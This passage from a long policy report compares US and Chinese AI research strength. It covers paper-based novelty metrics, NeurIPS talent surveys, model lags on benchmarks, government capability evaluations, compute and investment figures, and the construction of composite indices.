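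3. It finds the ten scientists closest to each area who have worked on the topic, and credits their countries.

Once two concepts come within a certain distance of each other on the map, they are more than nine times as likely to appear together in new research.

The second measure, prescience, identifies papers that were ahead of their time. The program estimates how likely a paper's combination of ideas was when it appeared and how likely the same combination is in later research. A paper that joined two topics nobody connected at the time would score highly if the connection later became routine. If nobody followed, the paper would have been surprising but not prescient. Lockhart and colleagues calculate prescience separately from a paper's keywords (content prescience) and from the mix of journals it cites (context prescience), and they count the top 10% of papers on each.

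China leads clearly in emergence. Chinese scientists appear in nearly three times as many emerging areas as American scientists, with four times as many people in each. China passed the United States in emergence per paper in 2016 and every other country by 2018. The change appeared later in citations. Across all the sciences, Chinese papers drew roughly level with American ones in citations per paper only around 2021. Lockhart and colleagues note that this delay is partly because China had less earlier work to cite.

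The results for prescience are more mixed than the paper's title suggests. China already produces the most papers with prescient combinations of keywords, though its rate per paper is somewhat lower than the West's. For combinations of journals, its rate per paper is much further behind those of the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe. The West is therefore better at connecting distant disciplines, but new ideas also start elsewhere. Lockhart and colleagues report that the overall pattern also holds within AI.

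*The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) measures how novel papers are, regardless of whether later research followed them. It finds that countries' shares of novel papers are close to their shares of all papers. The United States has 1.01 times as many novel papers as its share of all papers would predict, and China has 1.04 times as many. China's share of the novel papers is only 9%, so much of the data must predate its rise. Still, if countries hardly differ in how often they try something unusual, the Western advantage in prescience may come from how often others take up Western ideas.

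Prestige could be one reason for that. More researchers will probably build on an unusual paper from Stanford than on the same paper from a little-known university in Chengdu. Lockhart and colleagues acknowledge that prestige might explain the American and British lead, but point out that it wouldn't explain India's recent gains. They also suggest that Western institutions tolerate failure and reward work across disciplines. That is plausible, but their data don't measure how institutions treat failure.

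The measures have particular weaknesses in AI. The main analysis uses Web of Science, which covers conferences less well than OpenAlex does. Repeating the analysis on OpenAlex broadly confirmed the results, but AI papers cite many conference papers and preprints, so the mix of journals in their reference lists still reveals less about them. A computer scientist who borrows an idea from neuroscience through another AI paper would get no credit for crossing disciplines.

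Of the two measures that Lockhart and colleagues describe as forward-looking, only emergence can be used that way. Nobody can know whether a paper from 2026 was prescient until other researchers have had several years to follow it. Emergence can be measured sooner, but only once an area has attracted a fair number of papers. It would probably have missed IBM's statistical translation method in 1990, as Carbonell's panel nearly did. Prescience would have identified the method only after the field had changed.

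## Counting researchers and where they work

Paper counts measure the work a country's researchers have already done. They don't show whether those researchers have since moved abroad, or where they grew up or trained. Surveys of elite researchers can show this because they track people instead of papers.

### How the surveys work

MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, developed the usual method. MacroPolo (2019) first tried it on the 2018 papers of NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences, and later repeated it for 2019 and 2022. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* describes these steps:

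1. Choose a selective conference. NeurIPS accepts about a quarter of the papers it receives.
2. Draw a random sample of its accepted papers. For 2022 this was 186 papers with 867 authors.
3. Look up each author's first degree, graduate school and current employer on LinkedIn, personal websites and other public sources.
4. Treat the country of the first degree as the author's country of origin.
5. Count the authors by country of origin and by country of work.

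MacroPolo put the margin of error for its sample of 867 people at 7%. A random sample of that size would have a margin of about 3%, but co-authors often work in the same place, so MacroPolo's sample contains less information than a random one. A margin of 7% is about right for 186 independent papers.

### The Carnegie China study

MacroPolo closed in 2025, and Carnegie China, a centre of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, took over the tracker. The new edition, *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (Ma and Yang, 2026), still counts anyone with a paper accepted at NeurIPS as elite.

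The 2025 NeurIPS conference had 5,823 papers and 25,677 authors. Ma and Yang traced 10,280 of those authors using AI tools. According to *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026), the career histories come from OpenReview, the website that handles NeurIPS submissions, where researchers enter their own education and jobs. The table combines figures from the study with details from Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* and The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*.

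| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors traced | 3,153 of 9,617 | 10,280 of 25,677 |
| Work in the US | 46.4% | 34.2% |
| Work in China | 27.1% | 40.6% |
| First degree from the US | 20% | 13% |
| First degree from China | 46% | 57% |
| Of those with a US first degree, share working in the US | About 90% | 89% |
| Of those with a Chinese first degree, share working in China | 57% | 69% |

The American share fell because the conference grew faster than American research did. If the traced authors are typical, the number working in the United States roughly doubled, from about 4,500 to 8,800, while the number in China quadrupled, from about 2,600 to 10,400.

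MacroPolo's own figures for the 2022 conference were slightly different, at 42% in the United States and 28% in China, according to *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025). The difference is within MacroPolo's margin of error, but it reduces the American decline from 12 points to 8. A website called *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, which is separate from the Carnegie study, advertises a "Version 3.0" and puts 59% of elite researchers in the United States. That was MacroPolo's result for 2019.

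### The authors nobody traced

Ma and Yang had to leave out the 60% of authors whose profiles were incomplete. The Hindustan Times notes that the sample has too many university researchers and too few company staff. Ma and Yang think this affects the trend for Europe but not for the United States or China.

They may be right, but China's lead is small enough that the untraced authors could erase it. China is ahead by about 660 people among the traced authors, so the two countries would be level if the United States led by a little over 4 percentage points among the 15,397 others. As in the Korean expert surveys, a larger sample drawn the same way wouldn't solve this problem.

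Nearly every paper lists its authors' employers, so an assessor can easily find out where they work and would need career histories only for questions about education and migration. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) mapped the affiliations on all accepted NeurIPS 2025 papers. Using affiliations still requires some care, because many leading authors have posts at both a university and a company.

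The Economist separately counted more than 4,000 authors from the same conference. VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc áp đảo nguồn nhân lực AI toàn cầu* reports that 51% were of Chinese origin, and City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that around 37% of top researchers were based in China. Both figures are a few points below Carnegie's. They support the general picture, but neither count includes researchers who don't publish at NeurIPS.

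### Company researchers who stopped publishing

The best evidence on researchers who join companies comes from *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026). They matched about 150,000 computer scientists to their job histories and compared those who joined six big American technology companies with those who took tenure-track university posts. Five years after the move, the company group was publishing about 46% fewer AI papers, relative to the university group. They estimate that moves to these companies reduce the number of AI papers published by roughly 1,050 a year.

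They also found that having a paper accepted at ICLR, another leading AI conference, raised a researcher's chance of joining one of the six companies by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years. The comparison was with similar researchers whose papers were rejected. A survey can therefore count someone as a student but miss them a few years later, when they are probably a better researcher.

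Someone who goes from four papers a year to two still counts as one person, so a 46% drop in papers doesn't remove half of the company researchers from a survey. The people who went to these companies produced more highly cited AI papers than before. But the publication data end in 2023, and the six companies don't include OpenAI or Anthropic.

A simple calculation shows how much the missing researchers could matter. Suppose that for every 100 researchers in the Carnegie sample, there are some equally good company researchers who publish nothing. The numbers and locations used for these missing researchers are invented.

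| Missing researchers per 100 counted | Where they work (US / China / elsewhere) | US share | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 34.2% | 40.6% |
| 10 | 70% / 20% / 10% | 37.5% | 38.7% |
| 20 | 70% / 20% / 10% | 40.2% | 37.2% |
| 20 | 50% / 40% / 10% | 36.8% | 40.5% |

With the 70/20 split, the two countries tie at about 13 missing researchers per 100, or about 3,300 people in a conference of this size. The Hoover Institution (2026) counted 356 authors on the seven main papers of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, and American companies could plausibly employ nine or ten times that many unpublished researchers of this quality. But China also has researchers who don't publish, and if it has nearly as many as the United States, it keeps its lead. The survey is good evidence that China leads in researchers who publish at NeurIPS, but it can't show which country has more elite researchers.

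Secrecy may also explain some of the change in the ranking of employers. Google ranked first in 2022 and Peking University in 2025, but Google could have fallen from first place even if none of its researchers had left.

### Who counts as elite

Ma and Yang call NeurIPS authors the "Navy Seals" of the field, but the group now numbers more than 25,000. The conference accepted 1,428 papers in 2019. In 2025 it accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions, according to KrASIA, a news site that covers Asian technology. The acceptance rate, about 25% in 2025, has barely changed since 2022.

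A steady acceptance rate maintains the same standard only if the submissions are as good as before. If thousands of beginners start submitting papers, still accepting a quarter of submissions lowers the standard. But if the newcomers are as good as established researchers, there are more elite researchers, and a survey should count them.

Looking at a smaller group would help distinguish these cases. For 2022, MacroPolo separately traced all 955 researchers whose papers the organizers chose for oral presentation, and called them roughly the top 2%. But this standard also changed, since the organizers gave talks to 0.5% of submissions in 2019 and about 1.8% in 2022. It would be better to take a fixed number of papers each year, such as the 500 with the best reviews, and see whether the national shares match those for the whole conference.

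Many of the authors are also still students. VnEconomy cites an estimate by the data company Digital Science that 47% of China's top AI researchers are students, compared with 30% in Western countries. If those proportions held in Carnegie's sample, leaving out students would reduce China's 40.6 researchers per 100 to 21.5 and the United States' 34.2 to 23.9, putting the United States ahead. This calculation is rough because it combines two datasets and applies a Western average to the United States. Students do much of the work behind AI papers, so leaving them out would be wrong for most purposes. But a government that wants to know who could run a large project this year should look at the figures without them.

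### The few people who lead

A head count gives a first-year student the same weight as the scientist in charge of a company's main model. Sheehan and Zhuang's study shows why this matters. In 2025, they looked up the 100 researchers of Chinese origin in MacroPolo's 2019 sample who were working in the United States that year. Eighty-seven were still there, ten had moved to Chinese institutions, and three had gone elsewhere.

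This was a minor loss by head count, but of the ten who went to China, two founded companies, two took leading roles at large technology companies, and five became professors at top universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, started Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models are among the best that anyone can download. The *Business Times* of Singapore describes similar cases since then. Wu Yonghui, a former vice-president of research at Google DeepMind, joined ByteDance, and a former OpenAI researcher became Tencent's chief AI scientist.

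An assessor can study these people by starting from the leading projects. The Hoover Institution studied DeepSeek's 356 authors and found that over half had never studied or held a post outside China. That is strong evidence that China can staff a leading laboratory with people it trained itself. This method works only when a company names its researchers, and a long author list doesn't show who made the important decisions. A panel of experts would probably be better at identifying those people, since others in the field tend to know who they are.

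### Gaining and losing researchers

*Artificial Intelligence Knowledge Supply Chain* (2024), from the University of Virginia's National Security Data and Policy Institute (NSDPI), draws on a broader sample. It covers researchers who have published in any of fifteen top AI venues, so it depends less on which papers a single conference accepts. It uses publication records to estimate which countries train researchers, which keep them, and which lose them.

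NSDPI found that the United States trained about 30% of top AI researchers until 2016 but less than 20% since 2020. China was the only one of the 36 leading countries to train a growing share at home. Among American allies, only South Korea and Saudi Arabia gained at least as many researchers as they lost.

NSDPI reports that American retention of researchers has fallen steadily since 2009, while in Carnegie's data it was around 90% in both years. The two studies probably differ because they count different people. For example, a woman might have a first degree from Tsinghua University in Beijing and a doctorate from MIT, and now work in Shanghai. Carnegie counts her as a Chinese researcher working in China, so she raises China's retention rate and doesn't affect the American one. In publication records, she probably first appears at MIT, which would make her an American-trained researcher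 whom the United States has lost.

Carnegie's measure is therefore a poor guide to whether the United States keeps the foreign students it trains. Sheehan and Zhuang's follow-up is a better one, and it shows that most stayed. But its 100 researchers had all reached the United States by 2019, and younger researchers may behave differently. The Economist's analysis, as the *Business Times* reports it, found that the share of Chinese researchers with foreign graduate degrees who had returned to China rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025.

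Carnegie's net migration figures for 2025 show a gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States and a loss of 1,729 for China. Each figure is the number of traced authors who work in the country minus the number who took their first degree there. The figures therefore cover moves made over whole careers, some of them decades ago, so China could have a large "loss" in a year when more researchers arrived than left.

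### Dependence on researchers from abroad

Paper counts don't show how much American research depends on people trained abroad. The Hindustan Times calculated from Carnegie's data that 34% of the elite researchers working in the United States earned their first degree there. In China the figure is 97%.

Researchers from China are the largest foreign group at American institutions, making up 38% of top researchers there in 2022, according to a Paulson Institute estimate cited by KrASIA. Carnegie found that their share rose by four points between 2022 and 2025, while The Economist puts it at about 35%. It therefore isn't clear whether American dependence on them is growing, though both counts suggest that their share is at least a third. First degrees are an imperfect sign of origin, because someone who came from India at 18 to attend an American college counts as American.

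When a researcher moves from one rival country to the other, the gap between them changes by two, because one country loses a researcher and the other gains one. Suppose a quarter of the Chinese-trained researchers in Carnegie's American group moved to China. Using The Economist's figure of 35% for the Chinese-trained share, that would be about 300 people, and China's lead in the sample would nearly double, from 6.4 points to 12.4. Paper counts would not show the change until the researchers published under their new affiliations.

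This dependence is partly a strength, since the United States can recruit from the whole world while China relies almost entirely on its own graduates. But it also makes American research vulnerable to changes in visa policy. Stan mentions a proposed $103,265 fee for new H-1B visas, which many foreign researchers need to work in the country.

Governments can also raise retention by making it harder for researchers to leave. The *Business Times*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that since early 2025 Chinese authorities have advised top AI experts not to travel to the United States. Such pressure could explain part of China's higher retention, although better jobs at home are probably the larger cause. An assessor who wants to know which country researchers prefer should ask them, especially those with job offers from both countries.

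## Comparing the models countries produce and the resources behind them

Company researchers who stop publishing disappear from paper counts and conference surveys, but their work still reaches the public in the models their employers release. Anyone can test a released model within days. An assessor can count each country's important models, compare the scores of the best ones, or measure how long the trailing country took to match the leader's earlier score.

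### Counting notable models

Stanford HAI publishes the best-known count of notable models by country, using a database from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI lists a model as notable if, for example, it set a new best score on a well-known test, attracted many citations or has very many users. In April 2026 Stanford HAI credited the United States with 50 notable models for 2025, China with 30 and South Korea with five. By November the figures in circulation were 59, 35 and eight.

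The counts probably differ because Epoch AI keeps adding models to its database, including models from earlier in the same year or from past years, not because anyone corrected a mistake. The American and Chinese counts both rose by about a sixth, which left the ratio at roughly 1.7 to one. South Korea's rose by 60%, but only from five models in April's figures to eight in November's. If both sets of figures describe 2025, as seems likely, that increase doesn't reflect Korean progress. An assessor should compare years within a single copy of the database and give its date.

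A more basic weakness is that the count gives a small speech model the same weight as the world's strongest chatbot. It gives some idea of how many organizations in a country can build a respectable model, but a country could rank first without ever having the best one.

### The difference between the best scores

Stanford HAI's figure of 2.7% for the American lead in March 2026 comes from ratings on Arena, a website where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena calculates ratings from these votes, much as chess federations do from game results. The best models had ratings of around 1,500, so 2.7% is about 40 points. Under the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time.

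The percentage means little because a rating scale has no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the votes would be the same but the American lead would shrink to 1.6%. The better model's expected share of votes is a less misleading measure of the lead.

Score gaps are also hard to follow over time because testers keep replacing their tests. When the American company Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, the AI-testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 64.9 on its Intelligence Index. The firm gave the model 60 a week later, on a new version of the index, and 62 on September 1. Later that month, the model scored 50 on yet another version, according to a post from the firm that the newsletter The Code archived.

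The firm has since added a Progress Index for comparisons over time. The index places the main language models since November 2022 on one continuous scale, according to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

### Measuring the lag

Model lag expresses the gap as time. The procedure is short:

1. Take the follower's best score on a test.
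2. Find the date when a model from the leading country first reached or passed that score.
3. Subtract that date from the date of the follower's release, or from today's date.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used the Progress Index to compare open-weight models with proprietary ones. This currently amounts to comparing China with the United States, because the best open-weight model is Chinese and the best proprietary one is American. The Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 337. The first proprietary model to reach that level was Claude Fable 5.1, released on September 1.

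Raschka gives the last two lags in this table. The first lag uses the launch date in Franzen (2026), *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*.

| End date (2026) | What happened | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| October 23 | Moonshot launched the model | 52 days |
| November 4 | Moonshot released the weights | 64 days |
| December 3 | Raschka made his calculation | 93 days |

The launch date is best for judging what a Chinese company can build, and the date the weights were released is best for judging what anyone can download. The lag on December 3 describes where the two countries stand now, but the current lag grows by one day each day until a better Chinese model appears. A newspaper that quotes the current lag just before and just after a big Chinese release will therefore report a sudden recovery.

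Small differences in score can also change the lag greatly, because the leader's scores rise in jumps. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scores 323, only 4% less than Kimi K3.1 Pro. But Claude Fable 5 had already reached that level on June 9, so by December 3 Ergo was 177 days behind, nearly twice as far as Kimi.

Unlike the Korean experts' estimates of years behind, a model lag involves no prediction.

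### The gap since early 2024

Stanford HAI put the American lead on Arena at about 9% in January 2024 and 1.7% in February 2025. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?* covers the same period with a combined score from four tests, on which 100 is the best result at the time. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, scored 94.1, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, released seven months earlier, scored 95.5. Before DeepSeek V3, the strongest open-weight model was Llama 3.1, from the American company Meta, so early lags for open-weight models are a poor guide to how far China was behind.

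Average lags show no improvement. In the autumn of 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag of open-weight models at three months, and its figure for the period since January 2026 is four months. Raschka's lags for three well-known Chinese models did fall, from 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 when its weights came out in January 2025 to 95 days for Kimi K3 in July 2026 and 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro that November. But these were standout releases, and the lag was often longer between them.

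Sources even disagree about when China was closest. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, finds that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1, but R1's lag is the longest of the three that Raschka gives.

Change was fastest in the summer of 2026. In mid-June the best open-weight models, both Chinese, scored 44 on the Intelligence Index, and the leader scored 60. A month later, Artificial Analysis had Kimi K3 at 57 and the leader still at 60. Axios' headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) overstated the change, since American models had reached Kimi K3's level on the Progress Index about three months earlier. Still, officials who had relied on estimates of a six- to 12-month American lead had reason to be surprised.

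The American companies then released several stronger models. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives November scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Part of this 18-point gap comes from a change in the index, so it doesn't mean that China fell 15 points further behind after July. Broadly, China caught up a lot in 2024 and has since stayed a few months behind, though the gap has varied.

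### What the government testers found

The US government runs its own comparisons through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In November 2025, CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time, but still behind the leading American models. Its 2026 evaluations report how far Chinese models lag behind American ones.

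CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April on nine tests in five areas: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the results with a statistical method from school testing, in which each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The method estimates the abilities and difficulties together, so a model gets more credit for solving tasks that most others fail. CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro had 800 points, and the best American model in the comparison, GPT-5.5, had 1,260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times higher. If DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

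CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was roughly as good as GPT-5, which was eight months older. DeepSeek's own results had put it level with models that were only two months old. The two sets of results agree in mathematics, where every leading model scores above 90% and the tests can hardly tell them apart. The gaps appear elsewhere:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics from a Princeton student contest | 96% | 96% |
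| Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% |
| Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a Chinese model released on June 16. CAISI found it about as good overall as GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and about as good in cybersecurity as Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. That makes it six months behind overall and four months behind in cybersecurity.

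Much of China's apparent two-month gain on the United States between April and June may come from a change of tests. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro took eight of the same tests, and on seven of them their scores differ by about two percentage points or less. The only clear improvement was on the hacking challenges, from 32% to 39%. The second evaluation also left out the abstract puzzles, on which DeepSeek V4 Pro had done badly.

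In July, CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), tested Kimi K3's hacking ability and found it well below that of the newest American models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. A week earlier, Kimi K3 had come within three points of the lead on the Intelligence Index.

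The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda. This has some basis, since NIST lists advancing American leadership in AI among the centre's purposes. CAISI fixed its set of tests before seeing the results, so it couldn't drop those on which Chinese models did well. It could still have chosen subjects that suit American models, and outsiders can't repeat the tests it keeps private. The British results are a useful check because AISI has less interest in the outcome.

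### Why the estimates differ

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated the lag at six to seven months in October. The estimate for general ability in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* comes from Mozilla.

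| Estimate from | Date (2026) | What it covers | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | April | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five areas | 8 |
| Epoch AI | May | Open-weight models, general ability | 4 |
| CAISI | June | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 |
| AISI | July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cybersecurity | 4–7 |
| Mozilla | September | Open-weight models, general ability | 4 |
| Epoch AI | October | Open-weight models, cybersecurity | 6–7 |
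| Raschka | December | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 3 |

Most of these figures can be right at once. China is about three or four months behind on broad indexes and usually further behind in cybersecurity and on CAISI's tests.

**Choice of test.** In late October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, and was ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis then released version 5 of the index, on which GPT-6 Astra led Kimi K3.1 Pro by 57 to 46, although neither model had changed. Kimi K3.1 Pro's gap to the overall leader, which was Claude Opus 5.5 on the new version, grew from three points to 12.

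Multiplying the difference on each test by the test's weight shows where the 12 points came from:

| Test | Weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Points of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific research tasks | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 |
| Code changes to real projects | 15% | 46% | 25.5% | 3.1 |
| Very hard exam questions | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 |
| Research-level physics | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 |
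| The five other tests | 50% | – | – | About 0.5 |

The four tests in the upper rows, all new or heavily revised, account for nearly the whole gap. The two models were about equal on the other half of the index.

Companies can train a model on questions that resemble a public test, and the answers sometimes end up in the training data. Private tests make this harder, and 60% of version 5 relies on private questions or hidden answers. IT之家 concludes that the change removed inflated scores from the index. That may be partly right, but the new tests also include more science, and Kimi K3.1 Pro could simply be weaker at science.

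The analysis of 17 tests found the same pattern on a larger scale, with open-weight models eight to ten months behind on private tests and four to six months behind on public ones. But the private and public tests may cover different subjects, which could again explain some of the difference. To isolate the effect of training, a tester would need to write new private questions in the style of a public test and see which models' scores drop.

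**Test setup.** Many models let the user choose how much effort they put into a task. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 at the highest setting and 35 at the lowest, which costs a tenth as much. An assessor who ran it at the lowest setting would have put it 11 points behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. The setting also affects comparisons among American models. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Claude Fable 5.2 loses its lead one setting below the maximum, where it ties with its rivals at 62.

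Other details of the setup can favour either side. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a special prompt from its developer for the mathematics tests, and without it the scores were 5–10% lower. CAISI also switched off some of the American models' safeguards against dangerous requests. This is sensible for measuring what the models can do, but ordinary users get versions that refuse more.

A company can train its model on another model's answers, a practice called distillation. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese laboratories are widely believed to have gained a lot this way, though several deny it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so much weaker at hacking than it is overall. This is plausible, because American models refuse many hacking requests and so provide few answers to copy. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was closer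 to American models in cybersecurity than overall, the opposite of what this explanation would lead us to expect.

Distillation makes test scores a worse guide to a country's research strength, even though the scores still reflect what its models can do. If American companies succeed in preventing distillation, a country that depended on it would fall behind even though its scores had looked good.

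Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2, for example, tested models on building working attacks from known software flaws. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, the best publicly available American model scored 41%, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was not open to the general public, scored 57%.

The true lag equals the public lag plus the leader's delay before release, minus the follower's. Suppose the public lag is three months, American companies hold their best models back for four months, and Chinese companies hold theirs back for one. The true lag is then six months. If both sides wait equally long, the public lag equals the true lag. Nobody outside the companies knows these delays, and they may change from one model to the next.

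### Computing power

Training a leading model takes a huge amount of computing power, and the United States controls more of the hardware than any other country. Computing power is therefore an appealing indicator, but outsiders mostly have to guess how much a company uses.

Analysts can roughly estimate the number of operations used to train an open-weight model by multiplying the number of parameters it uses at each step by the number of word fragments in its training data, then by six. A model that uses 50 billion parameters at each step and learns from 30 trillion fragments needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. American companies rarely publish either number for their best models, so analysts estimate them from prices, speeds and reports about data centres.

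An error in such an estimate matters most when an assessor compares a guessed figure for an American model with a calculated figure for a Chinese one. Suppose analysts estimate that an American model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train when it really took 9 × 10²⁵. It would seem to have needed 33 times as much computing power as the open-weight model above, when it really needed ten times as much. The assessor would then overrate the Chinese researchers' efficiency and underrate the Americans'.

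Even an accurate figure for the computing power used to train a model would be a poor sign of research strength, because good research reduces how much a model needs. But finding a better algorithm takes many experiments, so the total computing power available to a country's researchers is a more useful figure than the amount used to train any one model.

Adding up that total is difficult because chips vary widely. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's Rubin chip can do 25 times as many low-precision calculations per second as Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT. But it moves data to and from memory only about five times as fast, and memory speed is the limit for many tasks. One Rubin could therefore do the work of anywhere from five to 25 of the Huawei chips, depending on the task.

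Location also complicates chip counts. Chinese companies have rented American-designed chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia, so a count of chips inside China would have missed part of what they were using. The US Commerce Department has since tightened its rules on such rentals. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that the developer of GLM has allegedly delayed releases as a result, and it estimates that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months. Because this is a forecast, based on chip supply and tighter defences against distillation, an assessor should record it separately from the measured lag until the next few Chinese releases show whether it was right.

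### Investment

Stanford HAI put private investment in AI in 2025 at about $286 billion in the United States and $12 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to one. This is by far the largest gap in the comparison. China is not years behind in research, though, because money does not translate directly into results.

The Chinese figure leaves out much of the state's money. China's national and local governments invest through "guidance funds", which buy stakes in companies that officials want to support. Stanford HAI itself warns that private investment probably understates what China spends. If state funds put in another $40 billion a year (an invented figure), the ratio would fall from 23 to about 5.5. The real amount is hard to estimate because funds don't always meet the targets they announce, and many of the companies they support use AI without doing any research on it.

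The American figure is incomplete as well. Private investment mostly means money that investors put into young companies, so it leaves out what Google in the United States and Alibaba in China spend on their own laboratories from their profits. A dollar also pays for more hours of an engineer's time in Beijing than in San Francisco.

A company's market value is an even weaker sign. Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, was worth $7 billion when it listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and about $65 billion by July, according to CAISI. Its 2025 revenue was $105 million. Investors had become far more optimistic, but the company can't have had nine times as many researchers or chips in July as in January.

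Investment is more useful for judging where a country is heading. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, argues that their long-term prospects depend more on economics than on ability, because companies need real revenue from AI to pay for the next round of investment. By that reasoning, an assessor judging whether Chinese laboratories can stay only a few months behind should track their revenue, any state support, and their spending on chips and salaries.

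## Combining the evidence into a judgement

By this stage an assessor has dozens of findings, some of which conflict. To reach an overall verdict, the assessor can calculate a composite index, which is a weighted sum of many indicators, or ask a panel to weigh the findings and debate what they mean. An index is easier to repeat and quote, but a panel can allow for each number's flaws. A panel is usually the better choice for judging research, with an index as part of its evidence.

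### How an index works

Indicators come in different units, such as dollars, papers and people, so the first step is to put them on a common scale. The usual method gives the lowest country 0 and the highest 100:

scaled score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

The index is then a weighted sum, with weights that add up to 1:

index = weight₁ × score₁ + weight₂ × score₂ + …

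Large indices combine their indicators in stages. Stanford HAI's index groups 42 indicators into eight "pillars", such as research, economy and infrastructure, and then combines the pillars (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024, *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*). Four senior members of the team each chose weights from 0 to 10, and the tool uses the median. They considered education and responsible AI important but gave them low weights because the data were patchy, so the weights partly reflect data quality. Users can change the weights on the website.

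Weighting everything equally at each stage of an index can still favour some indicators over others. *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* (Puerta Pereira, 2025) describes the 2024 edition of an index of government readiness for AI that was weighted this way. Having a national AI strategy was the only indicator in its group, while AI research papers shared a group with four others. As a result, having a strategy was worth 8.3% of the total score, while all of a country's AI research papers together were worth at most 2.2%.

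Adding scores also lets a strength make up for a weakness. A country with 90 for funding and 10 for papers gets the same average as one with 50 for each. Multiplying the two scores and taking the square root gives the first country 30 and the second 50, which makes more sense if a country needs both.

Stanford HAI fills each gap in its data with the median of all countries, which makes a country with many gaps look closer to average than it may be. This could matter for China, because five of the 42 indicators use data from LinkedIn, which has little presence there.

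### What the main indices measure

The Global AI Innovation Index comes from the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, a state body, and Peking University. Liu (2026), in *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布*, reports that the 2026 edition rates 46 countries on 41 indicators in five areas, including research, industry and international cooperation. The United States scored 78.44, China 60.49, and the third-ranked country about 40.

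Stanford HAI's tool gives the United States almost the same score as the Chinese institute's index does, but it gives China a much lower one. Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub* lists the 2024 scores from Stanford's tool as 78.60 for the United States, 36.95 for China and 21.59 for India. Each institution's results favour its own country more than the other institution's do, but this is weak evidence of bias because the indicators differ. The Chinese institute has also ranked the United States first in all seven years of its index.

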